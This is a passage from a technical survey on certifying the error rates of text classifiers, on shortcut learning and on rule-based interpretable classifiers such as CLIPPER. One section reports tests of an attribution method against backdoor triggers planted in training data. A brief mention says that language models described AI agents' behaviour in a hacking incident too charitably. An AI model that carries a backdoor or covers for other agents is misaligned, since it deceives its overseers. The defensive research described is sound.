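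Certifying several regions at once loosens the error bound for each one. With 20 independent certificates at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 64%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the analyst can divide the 5% equally, using γ = 0.25% for each region. No errors in 300 texts then gives a bound of 1.98%, twice as high as before. This correction works even if the regions overlap, because the chance that at least one certificate fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

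### Why the region has to come first

The calculation fails if the analyst uses the same labels to choose the region. Suppose 100 candidate rules each have a true error rate of 5%, and each covers a separate set of 60 labelled texts. Each rule has a 4.6% chance of making no errors on its 60 texts, in which case its bound would be 4.9%, slightly below the true rate. The analyst accepted that small risk for a single rule. But the chance that at least one of the 100 rules makes no errors is 99%, so an analyst who picks the rule with the fewest errors will almost certainly issue a false certificate.

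Greedy rule learners search in exactly this way, so neither a rule's training errors nor the guarantee of Frost and colleagues can certify it. One remedy is to test the chosen rule on fresh texts. Another is to certify all 100 candidates at once, with γ = 0.05% for each, but then a rule that makes no errors on 60 texts can only be certified to have an error rate of at most 11.9%.

### Thresholds on a confidence score

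A region can be defined by a confidence threshold instead of rules. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence is at or above the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and the text could go to a person. Lowering the threshold increases coverage but usually lets in more errors.

An analyst who tried 50 thresholds and kept the best would repeat the mistake above. Priye and colleagues avoid it by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They start from a planned threshold, test whether the bound u is below the target, and move down a grid until the first failure. They then certify the last threshold that passed. They don't need to correct for the number of thresholds, because they can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most γ.

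### When a certificate is out of reach

A safe classifier can still fail to get a certificate because there are too few labels. Priye and colleagues call the chance of getting one its availability and compute it exactly. If e* is the largest number of errors that still meets the target, and r is the true error rate, then

availability = P( Binomial(n, r) ≤ e* ).

Suppose we want to certify with 95% confidence that a region's error rate is at most 10%. A sample of 179 labelled texts from the region passes if it contains no more than 11 errors. A region with a true error rate of 5% passes about 80% of the time. The table shows how many labelled texts each region needs for the same 80% chance.

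| Regions certified at once | True error rate in each | Texts needed per region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of labelled texts needed to certify a region depends much more on the margin between its true error rate and the target than on the number of regions. It grows roughly with the inverse square of that margin, so shrinking the margin from five percentage points to one multiplies the labelling by about 30. In the film-review list, the score rule has an error rate of 5%, and certifying it against a 10% target would take 179 texts. The praise rule has an error rate of 8% on the reviews that reach it, and certifying it would take well over 1,000.

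Priye and colleagues measured how much of the input their method could certify in several applications, with a total failure probability of 10%. A classifier that blocked toxic comments was 89% accurate overall. At a precision target of 90%, it could act on 97% of comments under a single certificate, and on 85% when each of five groups needed its own. A language model that chose which software tool to call was 83% accurate, but at the same target it could act on only 17% of requests under one certificate and 9% under four. Lowering the target to 80% raised these shares to 79% and 41%.

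Small groups can be merged so that each has enough labels, and the choice of which to merge affects how much of the input can be certified. In simulations, a planner given the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more of the input than a simple method that balanced group sizes. A planner that estimated the error rates gained only 0.5 points, since it tended to choose groupings that looked good by chance. In a slightly different set of simulations, using half of the planning labels to propose groupings and the other half to choose between them raised the gain to 6.0 points, but random grouping achieved much of that gain.

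### Certifying how often the classifier answers

A classifier can satisfy an error bound simply by abstaining on nearly every input. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify three quantities together: an upper bound on the average loss among accepted inputs, a lower bound on the share accepted, and a lower bound on usefulness, defined as the value of accepted outputs minus a fixed penalty for each abstention.

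The method splits the data into three parts. The first is used to train the model, the second to set the targets and a grid of candidate thresholds, and the third only for certification. All the bounds hold for every point on the grid at once, so the operator can choose the most useful point that passes. If none passes, the method reports that the targets are infeasible.

The average loss among accepted inputs is hard to bound because it is a ratio whose denominator is small when the model accepts few inputs. A standard bound (Hoeffding's) uses only the range of possible losses, and its margin of error grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the minimum acceptance rate. Yu and Liu also use the observed variance, so their margin grows in proportion to 1/√π. At a minimum acceptance rate of 4%, this reduces the factor from 25 to 5.

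This raised the certified acceptance rate by 22 percentage points over the Hoeffding method on COCO, a collection of photographs in which the model labels every pixel. The simpler method did better on ADE20K, a similar collection where the loss was all-or-nothing. Yu and Liu tested only images, so the benefit for text classifiers is unknown.

### How far selective classifiers fall short of the ideal

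An ideal selective classifier would abstain on its errors first. If its overall accuracy is a, its accuracy at coverage c would be 1 for c up to a, and a/c beyond that. The film review network is 94.8% accurate, so with ideal ranking it could answer 94.8% of reviews without error.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, bound the gap between this ideal and actual accuracy by the sum of five terms:

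- noise, where the input doesn't settle the label;
- approximation error, where the model is too limited to learn the best decision rule;
- ranking error, where the model is more confident about some of its errors than about some of its correct answers;
- sampling error, from measuring on a finite test set;
- a remainder, from imperfect training and distribution shift.

Recalibration usually does little to change how a classifier ranks texts by confidence. If the corrected scores keep their original order, the classifier accepts the same texts at every level of coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. In the experiments, it lowered the ECE but hardly affected the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced both.

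Most of these experiments used images, but Rabanser and Papernot also tested Gemma 3 language models on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 12-billion-parameter model had higher accuracy than the 4-billion one (74.5% versus 59.6%) and a smaller gap, averaged over all levels of coverage (0.082 versus 0.107). The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

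A shortcut increases the ranking error. A network that makes full use of the score would give a 95% probability of "positive" to a review whose prose is evenly balanced. If that review is negative, the error ranks above many correct predictions, so raising the threshold would remove those predictions before it removed the error.

### Certificates for explanations

Other certificates cover explanations and are easily confused with bounds on errors. The trust regions of Dhurandhar and colleagues certify only fidelity, within a box around one input. Their algorithm queries the black box at points inside a candidate box. If every point passes, it tries a larger box, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. If fidelity is too low in 0.5% of a box, the chance that 1,000 uniformly random queries all miss that part is 0.7%. If fidelity is too low in only 0.01% of the box, the chance is 90%. The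 size of the bad part is unknown in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it, which weakens the guarantee.

The search needs no correct labels, because it only compares the explanation with the black box. A trust region could therefore certify an explanation as accurate even if the black box it describes is always wrong. The tests used image and tabular data. On a table of credit applications, reusing explanations within their trust regions took less than 20% of the queries that LIME would have needed to explain every case separately.

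Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, do work with text. They study a classifier that makes many copies of a text, masks a random 80% of the words in each, has BERT label every copy and takes a majority vote. The importance of a word is

(1/d) × P( a copy gets the winning label | the word is visible in it ),

where d is the number of words. Their certificate concerns an attacker who changes up to T words and thereby flips the label. It gives a minimum number of the changed words that must appear among the e words with the highest importance.

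The proof uses the fact that a changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. Let p and p′ be the shares of the vote for the old and new labels before the attack, and k the number of visible words per copy. To flip the vote, the attacker has to raise the combined importance of the changed words for the new label by at least (p − p′)/(2k). If that rise is large enough, some of the changed words must reach the top of the ranking. If the vote was already close, the number of changed words guaranteed to reach the top can be zero.

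Wang and Jia tested the method on SST-2, IMDB and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The guaranteed share of changed words rose when the method reported more words and fell when the attacker could change more words. They also tested it against a backdoor attack, in which someone plants trigger words in the training data and later inserts them into texts. On IMDB, the method's top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values, on which SHAP is based.

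A backdoor trigger is a planted shortcut, so this certificate comes closer to detecting shortcuts than the others do. But the guarantee applies only if the label flips after someone changes the text, so it doesn't cover a review whose author wrote "9/10" in the first place.

*Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) certifies the label of one input by pointing to training examples. The method assumes that the true rule belongs to a given family of classifiers and that at most b training labels are wrong. A certificate is a small set of training examples such that every classifier in the family that makes at most b mistakes on the set gives the input the same label. For linear classifiers with d features and no constant term, d examples are always enough if b = 0 and the full training data determine the label. With b wrong labels, the worst case needs at least (b + 1) ×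 d examples. A bag-of-words model with 10,000 words could need 10,000 examples for one certificate, even with perfect labels.

The work is purely theoretical, and its main assumption is that the family of rules contains the true one. This is a problem for shortcuts, because a family containing only rules about surface features excludes the true rule when the prose determines the correct label. In that case, the proof establishes nothing about the text.

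### How a shortcut passes the test

An error certificate covers only texts drawn from the same distribution as the certification sample. For example, the score rule labels every high-score review positive, so its error rate is the share of high-score reviews that are negative. The 8.3% certificate is an upper limit on that share at the time the analyst drew the sample, and it does not show whether the score determines the label.

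Suppose a website then starts printing the average audience score on every page, so that many negative reviews contain a high number. If the network still gets 60% of the negative high-score reviews wrong and none of the positive ones, the error rates change as follows:

| Share of high-score reviews that are negative | Score rule's error rate | Network's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the certification sample | 5% | 3% |
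| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Certified upper bound | 8.3% | 5.8% |

Neither certificate was wrong about the population it described. A larger sample would have made both bounds tighter and the false reassurance greater.

Priye and colleagues measured how certificates fail under shift, using classifiers that identify what a user wants from a virtual assistant and a precision target of 90%. When they raised the share of requests that matched none of the known purposes from about 6% in the original data to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Since only the mix of requests had changed, they could correct for it by reweighting the certification data. Reweighting with the true proportions brought precision back to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%. Precision reached only 86.7% when they used estimated proportions instead.

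They then left the requests unchanged and turned some confident, correct predictions into errors. Reweighting can't help here because the inputs haven't changed. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, with coverage of about 52%. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run. A monitor that checked a sample of predictions detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

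A failing shortcut resembles the second kind of shift if the analyst tracks only surface features. The share of reviews with a high score may stay the same while their labels change. A reader could see that the prose had changed, but a program monitoring the inputs could detect the change only if it represented the prose well enough.

### Calibrated classifiers that rely on shortcuts

Good calibration does not rule out a shortcut either. In the invented collection, a classifier that used only the score could give every high-score review a 95% probability of being positive and every other review 38.75%. These are the true shares of positive reviews in the two groups, so its ECE would be zero, although it ignores the prose and is only 68% accurate.

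In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz looked for this problem in five language models, each fine-tuned on eight text datasets. They used integrated gradients to measure each word's influence on a prediction, and counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut if any of its three most influential words was also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. The table shows the results for CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for.

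| Model | Shortcut share, CoLA | ECE, CoLA | Shortcut share, TREC | ECE, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 51% | 0.16 | 94% | 0.05 |
| BART | 54% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.02 |
| BERT | 67% | 0.11 | 97% | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa | 54% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa | 59% | 0.15 | 85% | 0.11 |

On CoLA, BERT was the best calibrated model and relied on shortcuts the most. Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely on shortcuts more, but TREC doesn't fit this pattern. BERT again relied on shortcuts the most there, but its calibration was by far the worst. Their measure is also so broad that it counts "awesome" as a shortcut for positive sentiment. It uses integrated gradients, which missed many of the planted words when Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT.

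A low expected calibration error (ECE) can't show that a classifier has learned anything better than shortcuts, because the error depends on whether the shortcuts work on the test data. On AG News, 92% to 97% of predictions counted as relying on shortcuts, and the ECE was 0.01 for every model. On a dataset of hateful tweets, the share was almost the same, at 92% to 95%, but the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts usually led to correct labels on AG News and often to wrong ones on the tweets.

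### Certifying each source separately

Issuing a separate certificate for each source of texts, such as each website, gives a stronger guarantee. If the error rate is at most 2% on every site, it is at most 2% on any mixture of those sites, so the guarantee still holds if the mix changes. Separate certificates can also expose a shortcut that works on only some sites. A rule with a 5% error rate overall might make no errors on one large site and have a 25% error rate on a small one.

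A bound that holds at every site requires more labels. With 20 sites, the analyst has to label 300 texts from each, or 6,000 in total, to get a bound of 1.98% at every site, even if none is misclassified. The failure probability can be divided unequally, and giving more of it to sites that are close to passing can help a little. When Priye and colleagues used a single noisy sample to plan how to divide it, coverage rose by 1.1 percentage points on average.

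Merging small sites would reduce the number of labels needed, but it could hide the differences the analyst is looking for. Priye and colleagues tested merging on requests from 18 everyday scenarios and found that certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points when they allowed mergers only within a scenario. They recommend keeping boundaries that have legal or ethical importance, and the same reasoning applies to boundaries between sources in a search for shortcuts.

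Separate certificates for each site don't cover new sites or later changes to existing ones. A shortcut that works equally well on every sampled site also passes every certificate.

### Certifying on texts where the cue misleads

A more direct test draws the certification sample from texts where the suspected cue contradicts the label, such as negative reviews with a high score. The score rule gets all of these wrong by definition, so it fails whichever ones are sampled. The test is more informative for the network, which may rely on the score to any degree.

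If u₁ bounds the network's error rate on high-score reviews where the score agrees with the label, and u₂ bounds it where they conflict, then for any share q of conflicting reviews,

error rate on high-score reviews ≤ (1 − q) u₁ + q u₂.

This guarantee, which the ordinary certificate lacks, holds however common the conflicts become, as long as the reviews within each group stay similar. The two bounds share the failure probability, as the bounds for any two regions do.

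Conflicting texts are hard to find when a shortcut works well. Only 1% of the invented reviews are negative and have a high score, so collecting 300 of them would require labelling about 30,000 random reviews, or 6,000 if a program first selected those with a high score. Showing that a classifier fails takes far fewer conflicting reviews. If the network mislabels six out of ten fresh ones, the same binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 30% on its error rate for such reviews, with 95% confidence.

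Analysts can create the missing texts by editing existing ones. For example, they could insert "9/10" into negative reviews with known labels and count how often the network misclassifies them. The certificate would then apply to these edited reviews, which may read differently from those that people write. If a language model does the editing, the labels also need checking, because an error rate like the 6% in UNMASK's edits would be several times larger than a bound of 1% or 2%.

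The analyst also has to know which cue to test. The conflicting group is defined by the true label, so it can be used to test a classifier but not to decide whether to accept new texts. A deployed classifier can identify which high-score reviews are negative only from their prose.

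## How much accuracy do interpretable text classifiers give up?

Partitioned models lose little accuracy because they can pass difficult texts to a black box. A model without a black box must label every text itself. In the invented collection of film reviews, replacing the neural network entirely with the two rules and the default label lowers accuracy by 5.8 points. Researchers disagree about how often such a loss occurs in real problems.

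### The dispute over a trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age or number of prior offences. Rudin argues that decision lists and logistic regression often do about as well as neural networks on such data after proper preparation.

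Rudin also objects to measuring the trade-off by running several algorithms once on a fixed dataset, as researchers usually do. An analyst who can read a model may notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

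Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, take the more common view that transparent models often sacrifice accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be very small. A person who looks for shortcuts by reading a model needs a small one, so the two positions differ less for this use.

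Shortcuts complicate the argument about repeated improvement, since removing one can lower the score on an ordinary test, as Wang and Culotta found.

### Current gaps on tables

In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) compared nine rule-learning methods with TabM, a leading neural network for tables. Their own method, TT-Sparse, trains a small network in which each unit depends on only a few yes/no features. After training, a program writes out each unit's behaviour as a logical formula. The prediction is a weighted sum of these formulas and the individual features.

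The table shows six of the 14 datasets with two labels. The number of conditions counts every feature test in the whole model.

| Dataset | TT-Sparse AUC | Conditions | TabM AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Income | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 |
| Electricity | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 |
| Jungle chess | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 |
| Forest cover | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |

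TT-Sparse beat TabM on five of the 14 datasets, which supports Rudin's argument. On the last three datasets in the table, it trailed TabM by 8 to 13 points, even with about 100 to 260 conditions. Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people cannot understand a rule set with more than about 50 conditions.

Very short models lost more. GOSDT, which searches for an optimal small decision tree, used five conditions and had an AUC of 0.666 on data from a bank's marketing campaign, compared with 0.935 for TabM. AUC may exaggerate this gap, because a small tree gives many examples the same score and so can't rank them against each other. Employees of a company that sells TT-Sparse wrote the comparison.

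### Why text is harder

A table about reoffending may have nine useful columns, but text has no ready-made columns, and if an analyst uses words instead, most of them are rare. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (Garg, Sharma and Liang, 2020) reports 3,075 different words in a collection of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. If "flawless" appears only once or twice in the training data, that data alone can't show whether the word is a reliable sign of praise.

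Paraphrase makes this worse. "I want my two hours back" and "a waste of an evening" express the same opinion, but a rule that matches one doesn't help classify the other. Rules that check only which words are present also ignore word order, so a rule that looks for "not" and "good" matches both "not good" and "good, not great".

A pretrained network has learned much of this before it is trained on any labelled reviews. It represents words with similar meanings in similar ways, and it takes word order into account. A conventional rule learner starts with neither advantage, but a language model that writes the rules can supply some of that knowledge.

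### How CLIPPER works

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built CLIPPER on this idea. It keeps the boosting loop and weighted rules of SLIPPER, but a language model writes the rules:

1. Draw up to 100 training texts, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
2. Show them to the language model with their labels and current importance, and ask for one rule that covers a sizeable group of positive texts. The model writes the rule as a short Python function.
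3. Run the function on every training text, and add up the importance of the positive texts it covers (p) and of the negative ones (q).
4. Keep the rule if √p − √q is higher than the same measure for a default rule that covers everything. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default's weight.
5. Update the importance of the texts as SLIPPER does, then repeat.

To classify a new text, a program runs the saved functions and adds up their weights, as SLIPPER does. This step doesn't use a language model, so the classifier consists entirely of the rules.

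CLIPPER sets the number of rounds by cross-validating SLIPPER, since running the language model many times would cost more. The experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. The choice of model seems to matter little, at least on tables, where the average error rates with six models were within 1.5 points. Asking for a complete classifier in one go worked less well, with an error rate on tables of 24.8% from 1,200 training examples, compared with 22.4% for the loop.

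### Results on spam and sentiment

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on five text collections. One contains SMS messages and another contains YouTube comments, both a mix of spam and legitimate messages. The other three contain single sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews, half of them positive. The researchers trained each method on the same 50 to 750 texts and used a quarter of each collection as the test set.

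The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over ten training samples. HS-Tree is a decision tree that moderates the prediction at each leaf using the branches above it. Among the other conventional learners, it had the lowest error with 200 or more texts.

| Collection | Training texts | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 50 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| | 200 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
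| | 750 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| YouTube spam | 50 | 18.1 | 26.7 | 18.0 |
| | 200 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| | 750 | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | 50 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 40.0 |
| | 200 | 25.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 |
| | 750 | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| IMDb | 50 | 40.7 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| | 200 | 33.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| | 750 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Yelp | 50 | 37.3 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| | 200 | 28.9 | 34.4 | 32.1 |
| | 750 | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 |

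With 750 texts, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for HS-Tree. SLIPPER oddly did worse on the YouTube collection when given more data, which inflates the gap between it and CLIPPER. CLIPPER still has a large advantage without that collection, with an average error of about 16%, compared with 24% for SLIPPER and 25% for HS-Tree.

Spam was much easier to classify than sentiment. A few stock phrases are enough to identify many spam messages, but people praise and criticise films in many different ways. Even CLIPPER misclassified a quarter of the IMDb sentences after training on 750 sentences.

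CLIPPER could use regular expressions, which can capture phrases and word order, while SLIPPER could check only for single words, but this explains little of the difference. When Kumar and colleagues limited CLIPPER to single words, its average error with 750 texts was 16.4%, only 1.6 points higher than with regular expressions. Most of the gain evidently came from choosing better words. On tables, where wording matters less, CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER was only 0.9 points when both built their rules from samples of 100 examples.

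### A collection with new labels

All five collections have been public for years, so the language model may have seen their labels in training. To reduce this risk, Kumar and colleagues added a collection of 1,138 abstracts of economics papers about inflation. The task is to identify the papers that use machine learning or AI, which make up 20.9% of the collection. The abstracts date from before the model's training data ended, but the labels were published afterwards. This is also the only text collection on which they tested CORELS. The table shows error rates in per cent.

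| Method | 50 abstracts | 200 abstracts | 750 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, regular expressions allowed | 13.2 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| CLIPPER, single words only | 13.6 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| SLIPPER | 17.7 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| CORELS | 16.0 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| HS-Tree | 23.1 | 15.8 | 13.4 |

CORELS did well with 50 abstracts but hardly improved with more. Its penalty of 0.01 per rule excludes rules about most rare words. The search also stopped after 10,000 steps, so the rule lists it found may not have been optimal.

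With 750 abstracts, CLIPPER still had the lowest error, but it was only 1.5 points lower than SLIPPER's. With single words only, CLIPPER did slightly worse than SLIPPER. CLIPPER may have benefited from remembered labels on the older collections. Alternatively, a few terms, such as "neural network", may be enough to classify most abstracts in this task, so SLIPPER could find them without help. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

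Kumar and colleagues also tried a much harder task, predicting from a patient's notes which of 55 medical calculators to use. Trained on 3,302 notes, CLIPPER was right 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%. Both sets of rules did much better than guessing, which would be right about 2% of the time, but neither would be much use as a complete classifier.

### RuleChef

In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) also use a language model to write rules, but without boosting. The model first writes a set of regular expressions for each label. RuleChef then groups the errors by type and prompts the model for corrections. It keeps a correction only if the combined score on held-out texts doesn't fall or precision improves. If rules with the same priority disagree, RuleChef uses the one with higher held-out precision, adjusted so that a rule with 95 correct matches out of 100 ranks above one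 with two out of two.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two systems on bank customers' questions from five of the 77 categories in the BANKING77 dataset. CLIPPER could also query how many training texts a draft rule would cover. With 200 training questions and the same language model, CLIPPER's error rate was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. CLIPPER had the lower error rate in all 50 runs, by an average of 29.7 percentage points.

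RuleChef lost mainly because its rules covered only about half of the questions. It gave the rest the most common label in the training sample, which was usually wrong. After a few rounds, RuleChef tended to replace its original rules with one broad regular expression per category.

The comparison suits CLIPPER better than RuleChef, which prompts the language model to put precision before coverage. In Kovács and colleagues' published run, which used a different language model, 126 rules covered 125 questions (62.5%) and got only three of them wrong. Because the rules labelled just 61% of all questions correctly, they make a poor classifier on their own, but they are a good set of rules for a partitioned model.

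### Estimating the accuracy cost

No study appears to have tested CLIPPER and a modern black-box classifier on the same spam or sentiment texts under the same conditions, so any estimate of the accuracy loss has to combine results from different experiments.

For sentiment, Garg and colleagues adapted BERT to three collections of 1,000 sentences that appear to be the same as CLIPPER's, training it on about 800 sentences, slightly more than CLIPPER used. For spam, Sahmoud and Mikki (2022), in *Spam Detection Using BERT*, report scores between 97.8% and 99.3% on four collections, including one of text messages. For the bank's questions, Kovács and colleagues tested three black boxes. A logistic regression on a network's representation of each question scored 95.0%, a version of BERT called DeBERTa scored 96.5% without task-specific training, and a prompted language model, Kimi K2, scored 98.0%.

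| Task | CLIPPER accuracy | Black box accuracy | Estimated cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.0% | 97.8–99.3% | about 0 to 1 |
| Bank questions | 92.0% | 95.0–98.0% | 3 to 6 |
| Yelp | 80.4% | 91.7% | 11 |
| Amazon | 80.8% | 94.0% | 13 |
| IMDb | 75.2% | 92.3% | 17 |

These estimates are rough. BERT's sentiment test sets had only 100 sentences each, so its measured accuracy could easily be off by five points. The two studies are most comparable on the bank questions, because both used 200 test questions and Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef's own test script. But Kovács and colleagues say in one place that this test covers 25 categories and in another that it covers five.

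The estimated accuracy losses for sentiment could also be too low. Garg and colleagues reached 96.8% to 98.4% accuracy by combining BERT with a smaller network, and using their results as the baseline would raise the losses to 16–23 points. Current language models are far more capable than BERT and might do as well without any training sentences, but none of these studies tested them on the three collections.

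A black box with no task-specific training isn't always more accurate, however. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), the language model Mixtral labelled 87.4% of text messages correctly, including 92% of the spam but only 83% of the legitimate messages. In CLIPPER's collection, where 13.4% of messages are spam, those rates would give an accuracy of about 84%, which is worse than the 86.6% from labelling everything legitimate. Mixtral is now an old model, and newer ones may not have this problem.

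*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) found that a classifier built on readable features beat a prompted language model on two of three tasks. One was labeling comments with emotions, where the categories are somewhat arbitrary, so a model needs examples to learn how the annotators used them. The other, HELOC, used a table of credit applicants. The prompted model called 77% to 85% of them "at risk" and was right only 50.7% of the time.

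### Closing the gap with thousands of clauses

Gao and colleagues compared how well BERT and rules from a Tsetlin machine identify the topics of articles in five collections of news and encyclopedia text. A Tsetlin machine learns many "clauses" that vote on the label. Each clause requires certain words to be present and may require others to be absent.

They also tried adding information from BERT to the machine's input. They used BERT to sort unlabelled news articles into 200 groups and trained a Tsetlin machine to identify the words typical of each group. When an article belonged to a group about sport, for example, they added words such as "olympic" and "team" to its features before training the final classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

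| Collection | Tsetlin machine | With BERT's groups | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.3 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| New York Times | 88.5 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| DBpedia | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Reuters, 8 topics | 96.2 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| Reuters, 52 topics | 84.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

The ordinary Tsetlin machine trailed BERT-large by 1 to 10 points. The version that uses BERT's groups trailed by about one point at most, but it is less transparent. BERT presumably has to assign each new article to a group as well. A clause can then apply because of a word that isn't in the article, and the clause doesn't show why BERT chose that group. The stage that learns the typical words also used 2,000 clauses, far more than anyone could read and check.

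### What the lost accuracy buys

CLIPPER's models are much smaller. On tables, the typical model had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings, although one had 74. For the bank questions, CLIPPER ran six rounds for each of the five categories, so it could produce at most 30 rules. That is more than the 15 to 20 that engineers interviewed by Heider and colleagues thought people could study, but someone interested in one category has to read at most six.

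The number of rules can be misleading, because a regular expression can contain many alternatives. Suppose a rule for film reviews matches any of 40 praise words or a score such as "9/10". This is one rule, but by the measure of Soegeng and colleagues it has 41 conditions. A reader could easily overlook the score in the pattern, and the rule's overall precision would hide it too, because it combines all 41 alternatives. An auditor can split the pattern and compute the coverage and precision of each part. RuleChef tends to merge rules into one broad expression, which makes the list shorter but harder to check.

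Rules in the form of code can be longer still. Kumar and colleagues also had CLIPPER write functions that extract values, such as a patient's age, from medical notes. The typical function had about 12 lines and three tests, and the full set for one kind of value had about 80 lines. A programmer can follow this code, but many people who use a classifier could not.

Comments in the code need checking too, because they can omit conditions. In one example, CLIPPER's language model wrote a comment describing a rule for predicting high income as covering educated, married people with consistent working hours, but the code also required them to be at least 30 years old.

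In return, people can repair a rule directly. RuleChef had a rule for finding quantities in court decisions that also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". Kovács and colleagues wrote one sentence of feedback telling the model to exclude such numbers, and the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. Repairing three rules, including this one, took 92 seconds in total. However, the score for another category, which nobody had tried to change, fell by 2.7 points.

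Rules also give the same answer every time and classify text without relying on a language model's judgment. Kumar and colleagues mention an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving AI agents. After finding that language models tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably, the investigators used AI to help design simple regular expressions for classifying the agents' messages.

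### Background knowledge as a source of shortcuts

A language model's knowledge can protect a rule learner from some shortcuts. If one website happens to print "rating" above every positive review, SLIPPER will use the word to predict that a review is positive, while a language model may select "superb" instead. But a language model also has learned associations, some of which involve surface features.

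*STENCIL* (2024) lists phrases that its authors expected to find in spam comments on YouTube. They drew on general knowledge, earlier work and ChatGPT, without looking at the comments. "Subscribe to my channel" is a reasonable sign of spam, but the list also includes "https", which would match any comment with a link, even a helpful one.

Rules from general knowledge can also be too broad. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) compared rules written by a language model with rules written by people. On IMDb, the average human-written rule covered 24% of reviews and labeled about 70% of those correctly. The average model-written rule covered 81% of reviews but labeled only about 59% of those correctly. The same pattern appeared for Yelp reviews, text messages and YouTube comments.

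CLIPPER scores every rule on the training data to filter out bad ones, but this check doesn't catch shortcuts that hold in that data. Suppose the language model proposes the rule "if the review contains 'Spielberg', label it positive" for the 1,000 invented film reviews. If five of the ten reviews with that name are positive, √p − √q is zero and CLIPPER rejects the rule. If nine are positive, the value is √0.009 − √0.001 = 0.06, so CLIPPER accepts the rule in the first round and gives it a weight of 0.92. The proposed rule may well match the reviews because both reflect the director's reputation.

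To measure how much CLIPPER depends on background knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced all meaningful names with codes. A column called "age" might become "a01", and a category such as "married" might become "v1". With 250 training examples, the average error on eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The error rose by 2.5 points on the reoffending data and by 3.3 on data about drinking water. It fell by 2.2 points on data about which students go to college, so the names may have led to wrong predictions there.

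The experiment shows that knowledge affects accuracy, but it does not show whether that knowledge is sound. The reoffending data include demographic features, and a stereotype about one of them could improve accuracy just as a fact about prior offences could. The experiment also used only tables. An equivalent test on text would have to replace every word with a code, because the words themselves carry the meaning.

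Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, disguised the subject of each table. Titanic passenger data became medical outcomes, and breast cancer data became observations of planets. Language models then wrote classification rules in plain English, and other language models applied them. On the disguised Titanic data, the rules were 78.4% accurate, compared with 70.5% for CORELS. The margin may not mean much, because the reported accuracy of always predicting the more common of two labels is only 46.3%, and that baseline should be right at least about half the time. The method also needs a language model for every prediction, so the written rules don't fully determine the label.

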